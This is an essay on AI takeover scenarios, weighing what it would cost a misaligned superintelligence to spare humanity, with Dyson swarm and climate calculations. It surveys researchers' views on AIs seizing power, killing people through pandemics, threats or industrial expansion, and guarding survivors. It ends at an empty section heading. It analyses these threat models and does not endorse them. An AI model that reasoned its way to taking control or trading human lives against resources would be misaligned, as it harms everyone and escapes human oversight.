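# What it would cost a misaligned AI to spare humanity, and whether a small cost would be enough

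## The argument that sparing humanity is cheap

Researchers who study AI risk disagree about whether people would survive if AI systems took control of the world. Many expect that the AIs would let humanity live, because humans would need only a small share of the resources the AIs controlled. Others expect everyone to die. Much of the disagreement is about how much an AI would give up by keeping humans alive, and whether it would have any reason to do so.

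A misaligned AI acts on goals that differ from those its developers and users intended. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at practically every intellectual task. Takeover means that misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over what happens on Earth. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, excludes cases where AIs get this power by paying or trading with humans and then largely keep their side of the deal.

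The dispute over how much an AI would give up by sparing humanity assumes that alignment has failed and the AI has taken over. The legal-affairs site Lawfare treats both how hard it is to align an AI and whether a misaligned one would manage to overthrow humanity as unsettled in its review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

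### Why an AI would want so much

Energy and matter help with almost any goal, which is the usual reason for doubting that an AI with strange goals would pursue them without affecting anyone. Soares, MIRI's president, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that whatever an AI was going to do, it could do better or faster with extra energy. An AI that wanted to prove theorems could run more computers. One that wanted to protect a single object could build more defences around it, and then build others to protect those defences.

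Some goals are satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources fulfils them completely, while more resources always serve a resource-hungry goal a little better. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), argues that a single resource-hungry goal among many gives an AI a use for all the energy it can get. If training leaves an AI with a jumble of a hundred goals, probably at least one of them can always go slightly better with slightly more energy. He also argues that if a developer built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and wanted nothing more, the developer would call that a failure and build another AI.

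An AI that wants energy would start with industrial expansion on Earth, growing an AI-run economy of machines that build more machines, and then expand into space. The obvious energy source there is the Sun, and the standard proposal for using it is a Dyson swarm, a very large set of orbiting collectors that captures most of a star's light. (Yudkowsky writes of a Dyson shell or sphere, but the difference hardly matters for people on Earth.) In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such a project leaves little sunlight for Earth unless the AI makes a special effort to let some through.

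Physics limits how many stars beyond the Sun an AI could reach. The reachable universe consists of the galaxies that something leaving Earth now at near light speed could eventually reach. The expansion of space is accelerating, so a spacecraft aimed at a distant enough galaxy would never arrive, because the distance would grow faster than the craft could close it. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. These are less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can now observe, and about three more become unreachable every year, so an AI might mind a delay.

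Ord also estimates the power available at each scale. The right-hand column below divides his figures by humanity's present use.

| Source | Power in watts | Multiple of humanity's present use |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity today | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | about 17,000 |
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | about 33 trillion |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| The reachable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | about 3 × 10³³ |

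These numbers assume the most widely accepted model of cosmic expansion, which Ord does not regard as settled science. They also depend heavily on the AI's speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, it could reach only a thousandth as much matter, which is still about 20 million galaxies.

### The size argument and the price argument

People draw two different arguments from these magnitudes.

The size argument is that space is large, so the AI will leave Earth alone. It doesn't depend on what the AI thinks of people. Yudkowsky calls it common among effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. Soares imagines an objector asking why the AI wouldn't just mine asteroids. He answers that it can mine the asteroids and burn the biosphere too, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect. The AI can also kill everyone without coming near them,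 because Earth freezes once a Dyson swarm blocks its sunlight.

Yudkowsky makes the point in terms of income. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but an AI that leaves a gap in its collectors is still slightly poorer than one that does not, and it gets nothing in return unless it values something on Earth. (A billionaire, he observes, does not hand over $77 merely because he can afford to.)

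This reply seems right, and Greenblatt, who is far more hopeful about human survival, accepts its conclusion. He writes that if AIs held effectively all power, did not care about humans and had no outside incentive to keep them alive, all humans would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion.

This argument adds a weak motive to keep humans alive, meaning one that counts for very little among the AI's aims. It holds that sparing humans would take so few resources that even this motive would be enough. Paul Christiano, who once headed language model alignment at OpenAI (Bove 2023), made this case in a reply to Soares's post. He guessed that an AI would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion more resources by killing humanity.

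If *c* is that share and *w* is the largest share of its resources that the AI would give up to keep humans alive, the AI spares humanity when *w* is greater than *c*. If *c* is one in a trillion, even a tiny *w* can be enough. Christiano estimates that a trillionth of present-day humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend much more than that on all kinds of goals, including treating fictional characters well.

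The size of space makes *c* small, but it does not make *w* greater than zero. An AI confined to Earth would give up a large part of its resources by keeping the planet habitable, and would do so only if it had a strong motive. Even with all of space available, the AI would still need some motive. The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) states this condition explicitly, saying that humanity might survive if the AIs endorse human welfare at least slightly. Christiano notes that the inequality also applies to a wish for humans to die. If so few resources are at stake, a faint wish of that kind would outweigh them as easily as a faint wish for humans to live.

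In a 2023 question-and-answer session for the podcast *Bankless*, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need to care about people only by a very tiny fraction to spare them. But he argued that developers would find a tiny amount of caring as hard to produce as the full amount. He compared it to a computer that runs Windows 11 only a small fraction of the time, since programmers would still have to write all of Windows 11. So in his view *c* is tiny, and *w* is most likely zero or else attaches to something other than living people.

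In practice, people mix up the two arguments. Yudkowsky complains that when he answers the size argument, people tell him that AIs will love humanity like parents, and when he answers that, they go back to saying that the Solar System is large. He insists that his 2024 essay refutes only the size argument.

In April 2023 Soares argued that a wholly indifferent AI would kill everyone, and that making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem. Christiano answered that an AI might well care slightly. He put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths at around 50%, and thought the other side put it at 99%. Carl Shulman, another researcher on advanced AI, agreed with Christiano almost entirely and added that warnings of near-certain death would mislead the public if they were false. Yudkowsky's essay followed in September 2024, and his book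 with Soares came out in September 2025. In its supplement *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they say it is overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone, but deny that the book's title expresses complete certainty. Greenblatt published his notes the same month. He guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all living people in expectation, and puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25%.

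### The questions in order

To get from "cheap" to "spared", someone has to settle several smaller questions, and each answer depends on the ones before it.

1. What does the AI spare? It might keep the whole living Earth, or only human bodies in a shelter, or only uploads, which are working digital copies of people's minds. Greenblatt ranks these in that order, from the most expensive to the cheapest.
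2. What do the survivors use? The running cost is the energy and matter that the AI gives up, year after year, to keep humans alive. A human body needs about 100 watts. A planet with oceans and a stable climate needs far more.
3. How much time does the AI lose? All used energy finally becomes waste heat, which Earth must radiate into space, and a planet full of factories can get too hot for people. An AI that holds back for this reason expands more slowly. What it loses in this way is the delay cost, and Greenblatt expects it to be larger than the running cost.
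4. What do the AI's goals make of that loss? To a patient AI, one galaxy in a billion may be a trifle. An impatient one might treat a month's delay as a serious sacrifice, and an AI with only satiable goals might not mind at all.
5. Does the AI have a reason to pay? It might care a little about people for their own sake. It might also expect somebody else to reward it for keeping them, such as an alien civilisation that it meets later.
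6. Do its rivals let it pay? An AI that slows down for humanity's sake could lose ground to one that does not.

Researchers can use physics and engineering to estimate fairly well what resources an AI would keep using to spare humanity. They can also estimate how long sparing humanity would delay the AI, though with much more guesswork. Nobody can calculate an AI's motives that way. This is awkward for the debate, because people disagree least about the quantities they can estimate best.

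### Deaths that a low price would not prevent

If sparing humanity takes few resources, that protects people only from an AI that would otherwise kill them for resources or as a side effect of using resources. According to Greenblatt, AIs might also kill people to win or keep power, or simply because they want them dead. He argues that very small motives to keep humans alive could be enough to prevent deaths from industrial expansion, but would do little to prevent killings for these other reasons.

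An AI might kill humans to gain power, regardless of what they consume. A takeover plan that includes a pandemic may have better odds than one without it, and an AI that is only modestly stronger than its opponents has little room to choose a less deadly plan. Christiano worries about weak AIs for this reason. They might threaten humans to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or they might find no reliable way to make humans harmless short of killing them.

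Soares thinks humans would remain a danger to the AI even after it had taken over, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to destroy humanity than to monitor everyone well enough to prevent this. Shulman replies that monitoring would also take few resources: several superintelligent guards for every living person would require little compared with the energy that keeps the person's body going. Shulman's answer seems better for an AI with secure control of the planet, because the guards would just be more copies of machines it already has everywhere. It is less reassuring for the months or years before that control is secure.

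Greenblatt thinks AIs that want people dead are unlikely but possible. Humans feature prominently in AI training, so a misaligned AI could end up with preferences about humans in particular, and acting on some of those preferences could kill people. He also counts it as killing if an AI changes people so much, without their informed consent, that they are effectively no longer the same people.

Greenblatt's rough probabilities suggest how much risk the cost argument leaves unaddressed. Given a takeover, he puts extinction through industrial expansion at 15% and extinction because AIs want it at 4%. Where expansion has not already killed everyone, he gives another 5% to extinction through the takeover itself. If the low cost of sparing humanity ruled out extinction through industrial expansion, his figures would still leave about a 9% chance of extinction, and the takeover itself would still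 kill around a quarter of humanity in expectation. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, so the 9% is also a rough guess.

Survival is also worth much less than a good future. If an AI keeps people alive on a billionth of its resources, they lose the rest and any say over what happens to it. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call that loss a tragedy on a cosmic scale, even if the survivors are happy. Greenblatt also expects a takeover to make the future much less good whether or not humanity goes extinct. Christiano says his view of AI risk hardly depends on how likely an AI is to spare humanity, because he finds a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of billions of deaths unacceptable.

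## Deciding what would be spared

The cost of sparing humanity, *c*, depends on what the AI keeps. An AI that leaves the oceans, forests and cities alone gives up far more than one that scans everyone's brain, stores the data and takes the planet apart. Someone could describe either AI as having spared humanity, but few people would be indifferent between the two outcomes.

### From an intact Earth to stored data

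Of the options, keeping Earth with its biosphere intact requires the AI to give up the most. The AI has to let sunlight through its Dyson swarm or replace it with something equivalent, limit its waste heat on Earth, leave most of the land, sea and living matter alone, and move its industry into space earlier than it otherwise would. The people on Earth could go on living much as they do now, but they would have no say over anything the AI wanted for itself.

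An AI could give up less by keeping Earth livable than by leaving it intact. People would still have breathable air, drinkable water, food and bearable temperatures, but the AI could cover the deserts and much of the ocean with machinery, grow food in vats and let the climate drift towards the edge of what human bodies tolerate. Most wild species would disappear, and so would many of the places where people now live. Christiano seems to have this option in mind in his comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he asks how much it would slow an AI down to keep Earth livable enough for humans to survive, a much lower standard than an intact biosphere.

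In a third option, people live in shelters or space habitats while the AI uses up the planet. Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research describe an AI that boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere but keeps humans alive in a shelter. Such an AI must supply everything that Earth now provides, including air, water, food, cooling and protection from radiation. It must also get people inside before the conditions outside kill them. The habitats would need only a tiny fraction of the planet's material. If each of 8 billion people needed 1,000 tonnes of habitat, the total would be 8 trillion tonnes, or slightly more than a billionth of Earth's mass. The survivors would keep their bodies and one another, but they would lose the planet and nearly every other species, and they would depend on the AI to maintain their habitat.

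Uploaded people need no air or food, but the AI has to scan each brain in enough detail to reproduce how that person thinks, then provide computers, power and simulated surroundings. People lose their bodies, and if uploading only copies them rather than moving them, they also die.

The option that takes the fewest resources is to store information about people without running it. The AI might keep brain scans or preserved brains, which need storage space and a little upkeep. The discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that an AI in a hurry could digitise everyone at the start, then upload or physically rebuild them when that became convenient. To use even less, an AI could skip the scans, keep only genetic data and internet archives, and later use these to raise a new humanity, with AIs standing in for the first human society. That would preserve a future for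 humanity but kill everyone now alive, a point conceded in the same discussion.

Each option also leaves open how many people survive and for how long. An AI could shelter a thousand people or all 8 billion, for one generation or until the stars burn out. One forecast in the comments under Soares's post gives rough odds that a takeover kills nearly everyone, but it excludes cases where the AI lets everyone live a normal lifespan and ends human civilisation after that.

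### What the options cost

The estimates below are shares of all the resources the AI could eventually obtain. Christiano's range applies to a livable Earth, and the other figures are Greenblatt's. The right-hand column converts them into power, using Ord's figure for the reachable universe.

| What survives | Share of long-run resources | Equivalent power output |
|---|---|---|
| Earth with its biosphere intact | probably under 1 in a billion | less than the Milky Way |
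| Earth, livable but altered | 1 in a trillion to 1 in a billion | 100 million Suns to the whole Milky Way |
| Humans in shelters | more than uploads, less than an intact Earth | between the rows above and below |
| Uploads | perhaps 1 in a trillion, possibly less | about 100 million Suns |
| Stored data | no estimate | unknown |

Running 8 billion uploads would not take 100 million Suns. Even an intact Earth receives only 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of the power in the reachable universe. A billionth of that power is more than 10²⁰ times what Earth receives. So these estimates must mostly reflect what the AI would lose through delay, which Greenblatt expects to dominate, rather than the energy needed to sustain humanity.

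This helps with an apparent contradiction in Greenblatt's writing. *The title is reasonable* (Raemon, 2025) defended the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and Greenblatt and Soares argued in the comments. Greenblatt wrote there that once AIs have fully secured their power, making uploads is "barely cheaper" than keeping physical humans alive. He put the difference at somewhere between nothing and a factor of a thousand. (Read literally, the second half of his sentence makes uploads more expensive, but that would contradict the first half.) But in his notes, published the same month, he wrote that uploads might cost much less than preserving Earth.

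A thousand times a trillionth is a billionth, so even the top of the range in his comment is consistent with the notes. The comment is also about physical humans, who might be in shelters, while the billionth is for preserving Earth.

If only energy use mattered, a factor of a thousand would greatly understate the difference between keeping people physically alive and uploading them. The sunlight that falls on Earth comes to 25 million watts per person, and a human brain runs on about 20. But either option would also delay the AI at the start. To shelter people, it would have to build the shelters, collect everyone and hold back the worst environmental damage until they are inside. To upload people, it would have to build scanners and reach everyone while they are still alive. Greenblatt expects the two delays to be comparable. He thinks that once the AI's expansion is well under way, it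 could give humans an entire star and the loss would be negligible compared with that initial delay.

If he is right, the AI would give up much more by leaving Earth intact than by providing shelters, because only an intact Earth requires it to restrain its industry there for as long as it would otherwise have used the planet. It would give up about the same amount for shelters as for uploads. The order could even change for an AI that took over before it knew how to scan a brain. It might find shelters quicker to build than scanners, or it might preserve brains chemically and scan them later.

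All these figures are admitted guesses, and no one has published a detailed engineering estimate to support them. Their ranking seems more trustworthy than the numbers.

### What a weak motive would buy

Suppose an AI would give up at most one part in 100 billion of its resources to keep humans alive. If keeping them as uploads takes a trillionth of its resources, that is a tenth of the limit. If keeping Earth intact takes anything close to a billionth, that is over the limit. Greenblatt himself warns that a very small motive would not necessarily stop an AI from boiling the oceans.

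On Greenblatt's figures, about a trillionth of an AI's resources would be enough to preserve humans as uploads, but keeping Earth intact may take up to a thousand times as much. People who argue that sparing humanity would take few resources often overlook this difference. They say that almost any concern for humans would justify using a trillionth, and conclude that life on Earth will go on. Anyone who claims that Earth would be left intact needs to argue for a correspondingly stronger motive.

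Even an AI with a strong enough motive to give up Earth's resources might not leave Earth intact, because its choice also depends on what the motive is about. If the AI wants human minds to continue, uploads may satisfy it completely, and it has no reason to leave the oceans unused. If it wants to respect what existing people want for themselves, it has a reason not to upload anyone who would regard that as dying. Greenblatt finds the second kind of motive fairly natural, and points out that keeping people physically alive takes few extra resources. One objection is that "keep these people as they are, where they are" is a very specific thing for an AI to want, and that slight concern for humans could easily take some distorted form instead.

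Greenblatt's reply addresses how much the AI would have to give up, but not why it would want that particular outcome. A forecast that people will survive on Earth therefore needs evidence about both what the AI cares about and how much it cares.

### Which outcomes count as survival

Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person did not consent and would still object on reflection, either to the uploading itself or to what happens to them afterwards. He defines extinction as the death, in this sense, of every human within 300 years as a result of a takeover. He excludes humans whom the AI might later create or simulate without any real connection to people now living. This would probably exclude a population raised from stored genomes, although he doesn't discuss the case.

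He also accepts that a paused upload that never runs again is dead. But he argues that running some uploads takes so few resources on a cosmic scale that an AI with any motive to run them would do so.

Consent is a weak safeguard because an AI that controls the world also controls the alternatives people are offered. If it offers them either a bare shelter or a simulated life of enormous luxury, most might choose the simulation, and their choice would be little evidence of whether they thought they would survive it. Asking what people would accept on reflection doesn't solve the problem, since the AI would be predicting their answers.

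Soares counts far more outcomes as "death". In his exchange with Greenblatt under Raemon's post, he includes cases where the AI sells digital backups of humanity to aliens, or replaces humans with creatures that resemble them as dogs resemble wolves. In 2023 he called it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to alien trading partners. But he thinks most of the less exotic ways for humanity to continue involve something that ordinary people would plainly call death.

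Part of his case is that a book title has no room for exceptions, and he expects that a caveat about aliens buying copies of people would confuse most readers. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he also observed that people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding that death may not be the end. He agrees that he shouldn't say humanity will die if he expects it to live on, confined to the Solar System with primitive technology, but he considers that outcome unlikely.

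Soares's usage seems right for brain scans that nobody runs, and reasonable for scans sold to an unknown buyer. It is harder to defend for people who freely choose to be uploaded and then live for thousands of years. Many of them would say they had survived, and to call that death is to take a side in an old argument about personal identity.

Greenblatt and Soares would still disagree about whether an AI would keep humans physically alive even if they both counted every upload as a death. Greenblatt told Soares that he was happy to count non-consensual uploading as death and that this made little difference to his view. He expects at least some humans to be alive in the ordinary sense in most cases where AIs take over. Soares said that, apart from the question of definition, he finds the survival scenarios less likely than Greenblatt does.

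### Guarding the survivors

Living people could also build another AI, so Soares thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them. He expects people, whom he calls "clever antagonists", to try to get around any monitoring.

Shulman thinks the AI could spare the resources for several AI guards per person. He says the guards could also do other work, such as running the human habitat and controlling its technical equipment. The AI would need some of them anyway. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise predicts that the machinery that keeps humanity safe and harmless would use only a fraction of the resources the AI has already set aside for humans.

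Shulman's conclusion holds even if the guards use far more energy than he expects. Suppose each person needs ten guards that use a kilowatt each. That is 10 kilowatts per person, a hundred times the 100 watts a human body uses. For 8 billion people, the total is 8 × 10¹³ watts, which is several times humanity's present energy use but only about one part in 5 trillion of the Sun's output.

Soares and Shulman are partly answering different questions. Soares's post is about an AI that is completely indifferent to humans. Such an AI gains nothing from guarding people, so killing them is the better choice for it, however few resources the guards would take. An AI with a weak motive to keep humans alive can count the guards among the resources needed to spare them, and on these numbers the guards add little.

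The AI could lose more from the chance that the guards fail than from the resources it spends on them. For an AI that wants as many resources as possible on average, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is as bad as losing a billionth of its resources for certain. That loss would equal the top estimate for preserving Earth and would be a thousand times Greenblatt's figure for uploads.

Christiano writes that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spare humanity using much less than a trillionth of its resources, with much less than a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity would seriously inconvenience it. This is plausible for an AI that already controls every factory and computer on the planet. But nobody knows how to estimate such a small risk, especially when a surviving humanity might have billions of years to escape.

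The risk also depends on which option the AI chooses. People on an intact Earth could have laboratories, tools and a whole planet to hide things in. People in a habitat would have only what the AI allowed them. Uploads would live inside a computer that the AI controlled and might have no access to physical machinery, and stored scans could not plot anything. An AI worried about rivals would therefore have a second reason, besides saving resources, to prefer the versions of humanity that the fewest people would call alive.

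## The energy and matter needed to keep Earth habitable

An AI that leaves Earth intact gives up the planet's rock and metal and the sunlight that falls on it. That sunlight is less than a billionth of the Sun's output, as people usually say, but an AI would need a good deal of engineering to limit its loss of sunlight to that amount.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light has travelled the distance *d* to Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, catches whatever falls on a disc of area π*R*². Its share is

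π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = *R*² ÷ 4*d*²

Earth's radius, *R*, is 6.37 × 10⁶ metres and its distance from the Sun, *d*, is 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres, so Earth intercepts 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷.

Yudkowsky uses the same fraction in his 2024 essay. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies correctly gives the ratio as one in 2.2 billion, but it gives the percentage as 0.0000045, which is 100 times too high and should be 0.000000045. This error doesn't affect the book's argument. Greenblatt's billionth is a different quantity, a share of the AI's long-run resources.

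At 100 watts each, 8 billion human bodies use 800 gigawatts, about a 200,000th of the sunlight reaching Earth. Yudkowsky uses this to argue against the claim that an AI would spare Earth because the Solar System is large. He argues that if an AI wanted to keep people alive, a tiny fraction of Earth's own sunlight would be enough, so the size of the Solar System wouldn't matter.

The 800 gigawatts cover only the energy in people's food. If crops turn 1% of the light they receive into food, feeding everyone takes 8 × 10¹³ watts of light, a hundred times as much. That is still only about 1/2,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Most of the rest warms the land, air and oceans and drives the weather, and people living on an open planet need that too.

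### Building a swarm from Mercury

Whether Earth keeps its sunlight depends on what the AI builds around the Sun. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who proposed such structures in 1960, soon had to explain that he meant a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits, not a solid shell, which he thought mechanically impossible (Wright, 2020, *Dyson Spheres*). The star would exert no net pull on a rigid shell around it, so nothing would keep the shell centred, and any small push could eventually send it drifting into the star.

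In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation might build a swarm of solar collectors as a step towards launching probes to other galaxies. The civilisation would turn half of Mercury's mass into collectors and place them at Mercury's distance from the Sun, 58 million kilometres. Spread over a sphere of that radius, the material would come to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to iron half a millimetre thick.

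The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A third of the sunlight the collectors catch reaches Mercury as useful power, and a tenth of that power is used to lift material into space. Machines then take five years to turn the material into collectors, which power the next round of mining. Because each round is larger than the last, the whole project takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves Mercury in the last four years.

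People on Earth would notice almost no change for most of that time. The essay *Welfare biology and AI*, which considers what a superintelligence might do to wild animals, estimates that sunlight would hardly change through year 27 and fall by a few percent during year 28. Nearly all of the loss would come in the final two or three years.

Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in 79 minutes. Expanding the solar panels from one square kilometre to a swarm that can use the Sun's output takes almost all of the 31 years.

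Heat is the main problem with this schedule. The blogger thequantummilkman points out in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that near the end, much of the Sun's power would be going to one small planet. If all of it became heat there, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. Rock and iron melt at around 2,000 kelvin, and the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000. A surface at 2,000 kelvin can radiate 6.7 × 10¹⁹ watts. If the AI must shed one joule of heat for every joule it spends on lifting, taking Mercury apart would take about 850 years at that temperature and more than 50 years at 4,000 kelvin.

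This objection seems sound for the published design, but an AI could avoid most of the problem by making the collectors thinner. *Welfare biology and AI* estimates that a swarm made of film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, with supporting struts, would have a mass of about 10²¹ kilograms, or 0.3% of Mercury's. Lifting that much material off Mercury would take about 9 × 10²⁷ joules. At 2,000 kelvin, the planet's surface could radiate the same amount of energy as heat in a little over four years. The AI could also mine asteroids, as thequantummilkman suggests, since many small bodies cool more easily than one large one.

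The 31-year figure is best read as an illustration, because it assumes a five-year processing time for machines nobody has built. Armstrong and Sandberg say the details matter little as long as each round of collectors can power the next.

### Leaving a gap for Earth

Earth receives only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, but keeping it fully lit would take a larger gap in the swarm than that share suggests, because the Sun is 1.4 million kilometres wide. If the Sun were a point, a hole 2,500 kilometres in radius at Mercury's distance would light the whole Earth. With the real Sun, someone on Earth would see only about a 30,000th of its face through that hole, and Earth would get about a 30,000th of its present light.

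The light that travels from the Sun's disc to Earth's disc fills a long tapering cone, 696,000 kilometres in radius at one end and 6,400 at the other. Mercury's distance is 38.7% of the way along, so the cone's radius there is

0.613 × 696,000 + 0.387 × 6,400 ≈ 429,000 kilometres

A hole of that size in a shell 57.9 million kilometres in radius takes up this share of its area:

429,000² ÷ (4 × 57,900,000²) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

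That is about 30,000 times Earth's share of the sunlight. But nearly all the light that comes through the hole misses Earth, because it has spread into a beam about 2.2 million kilometres in radius by the time it gets that far. The AI could catch almost all of the light that misses Earth with extra collectors at that distance, which would increase the swarm's area by less than 0.05%. These collectors would have to radiate their heat away from Earth. They would bring the lasting loss back down to roughly 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

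The hole also has to follow Earth. A collector at Mercury's distance circles the Sun in 88 days, while Earth takes a year, so a hole between ordinary orbiting collectors would soon move out of line with Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this in a note to their web page, where they say a hole that follows Earth is physically possible but not easy to set up.

*Welfare biology and AI* proposes keeping a ring clear all the way round the swarm, in the plane of Earth's orbit. The ring would cover about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere if the Sun were a point, but because the Sun has width, it would have to cover about 0.7%. The essay also overlooks the fact that the plane of every free orbit passes through the Sun, so a collector on a tilted orbit must cross Earth's plane twice on each trip round. Orbiting collectors at Mercury's distance therefore can't keep out of the ring. Only sheets light enough to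 be held up by the pressure of sunlight, at about a gram per square metre, could do so.

The essay's other proposal, which works better, is for each collector to move aside when it is about to pass between Earth and the Sun. The essay suggests small thrusters for this, but a collector could simply turn edge-on instead. A collector orbiting in Earth's plane would cross the cone once every 116 days, taking about six and a half hours each time. Most collectors orbit at an angle to that plane and would cross far less often. The average loss across the swarm would be the same 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ as for a hole, before any outer collectors recovered the light.

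Much of the necessary control over the collectors would exist anyway, because an AI that wants all of the Sun's light has to coordinate them. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) gives a formula for small satellites on random orbits that block one another's light. If their total area is τ times the area of the sphere, they catch a share 1 − *e*^(−τ) of the light. Enough collectors to cover the sphere once would therefore catch 63%. To catch 99%, the AI would need 4.6 times as many collectors or would have to manage their orbits.

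A managed swarm of solar collectors needs only one more rule to protect Earth's daylight, which is to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the planet. The AI would have to maintain this gap for as long as people live on Earth. *Welfare biology and AI* notes that without maintenance, broken and drifting collectors would gradually shade the planet.

### The swarm's waste heat

A gap in the swarm is not enough by itself, because the collectors radiate nearly all the energy they catch as infrared waste heat. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) therefore sets the heat output of a complete sphere equal to the total output of its star. Earth, outside the swarm, would receive about as much power in infrared as it now receives in sunlight.

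If direct sunlight comes through a gap as well, Earth takes in twice its present power. A body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so Earth would have to warm by a factor of 2^(1/4), or 1.19, to radiate twice as much. Applying that factor to the average surface temperature raises it from about 288 kelvin (15 °C) to 342 kelvin (69 °C), an increase of 54 degrees. The increase is 48 degrees if the factor is applied instead to 255 kelvin, the temperature at which Earth as a whole radiates to space.

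The real outcome would be worse than either figure. Earth reflects about 30% of incoming sunlight but would absorb nearly all of the infrared. Warmer oceans would also put more water vapour into the air, which would trap still more heat. Past some threshold, this feedback would continue until the oceans evaporated, which climate scientists call a runaway greenhouse. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013) puts the threshold at an average of 375 watts of sunlight per square metre, compared with 341 today. Estimates collected in *Dependence of the onset of the runaway greenhouse effect* (2018) range from 102% to 121% of present sunlight. These models heat the planet with sunlight rather than infrared, but 200% is so far above all of these estimates that the difference is very unlikely to save the oceans.

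An AI that wanted to keep Earth habitable would therefore have to steer the heat away. *Welfare biology and AI* estimates that extra heat equal to 1% of Earth's sunlight warms the planet by about 0.7 degrees. To keep the warming below that, the AI would have to stop 99% of the swarm's infrared from reaching Earth.

To keep the swarm's heat away from Earth, the AI could fit each collector with radiators that never face Earth, though this would complicate every collector. It could instead put a filter between the swarm and Earth that lets sunlight through and reflects infrared. Nearly all of the Sun's light has wavelengths shorter than 3 micrometres, while a swarm at Mercury's distance, at about 360 °C, would radiate mostly at longer ones. Some of the swarm's heat would still leak through. The swarm would stretch across 45 degrees of Earth's sky, so a filter 1.5 million kilometres from Earth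 would need a radius of about 630,000 kilometres. The filter would be wider than the Moon's orbit, but its area would be only 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm's.

Building outside Earth's orbit avoids the shading but makes the heat harder to deal with. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) concluded that life on Earth could continue only if a swarm of solar panels lay beyond Earth's orbit. Even there, a complete swarm would trap enough heat to warm Earth by 140 degrees, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters suggests a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, covering 22% of the sphere (pv magazine). It would turn 4% of the Sun's power into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 degrees.

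An AI that stopped at 22% coverage would give up 78% of the electricity it could have generated with the same kind of panels. That loss is enormous compared with the fraction both sides quote, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but it assumes that the AI does nothing clever with its waste heat. A superintelligence would presumably do better. Still, the quoted fraction already assumes that the AI has solved the waste-heat problem and thought it worth solving.

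### Whether a shaded Earth would freeze

Soares's claim that Earth would freeze behind a Dyson swarm is common. A student page at the University of Alaska Fairbanks says that a planet outside the sphere would get no energy, and everything on its surface would freeze and die. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) says more cautiously that less energy would reach Earth's surface and that other life would be much less likely to survive. *Welfare biology and AI* predicts that the surface would freeze within months and the oceans over centuries.

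Climate models seem to support this. In the model used in *Climate and ocean circulation changes toward a modern snowball Earth* (2026), a 6% cut in sunlight is enough to cover the modern Earth in ice, while in earlier models it took cuts of 8% to 10.5%. But these models only remove sunlight, whereas a swarm inside Earth's orbit would replace the missing light with infrared.

If the swarm radiated all of its heat evenly, Earth would still receive an average of 341 watts per square metre. A planet that absorbed all of that would settle at about 279 kelvin, or 5 °C, which is about ten degrees colder than today's average but still above freezing. The temperature is a rough estimate, since the infrared would heat the air from above and nobody seems to have run a full climate model of this scenario.

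The temperature would fall further if the AI sent some of the energy out of the Solar System, for instance by launching probes. If a third of the Sun's output left this way, the same calculation would give about −21 °C. The AI might also direct its heat above and below the plane of the planets to keep its own outer machines cool, in which case Earth really would freeze.

Earth might overheat, freeze or stay near its present temperature, depending on where the AI puts its solar collectors and where it sends their waste heat. If the collectors block Earth's sunlight, plants would stop growing, and people would starve without the AI's help even if the temperature stayed comfortable.

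### Sending light to Earth

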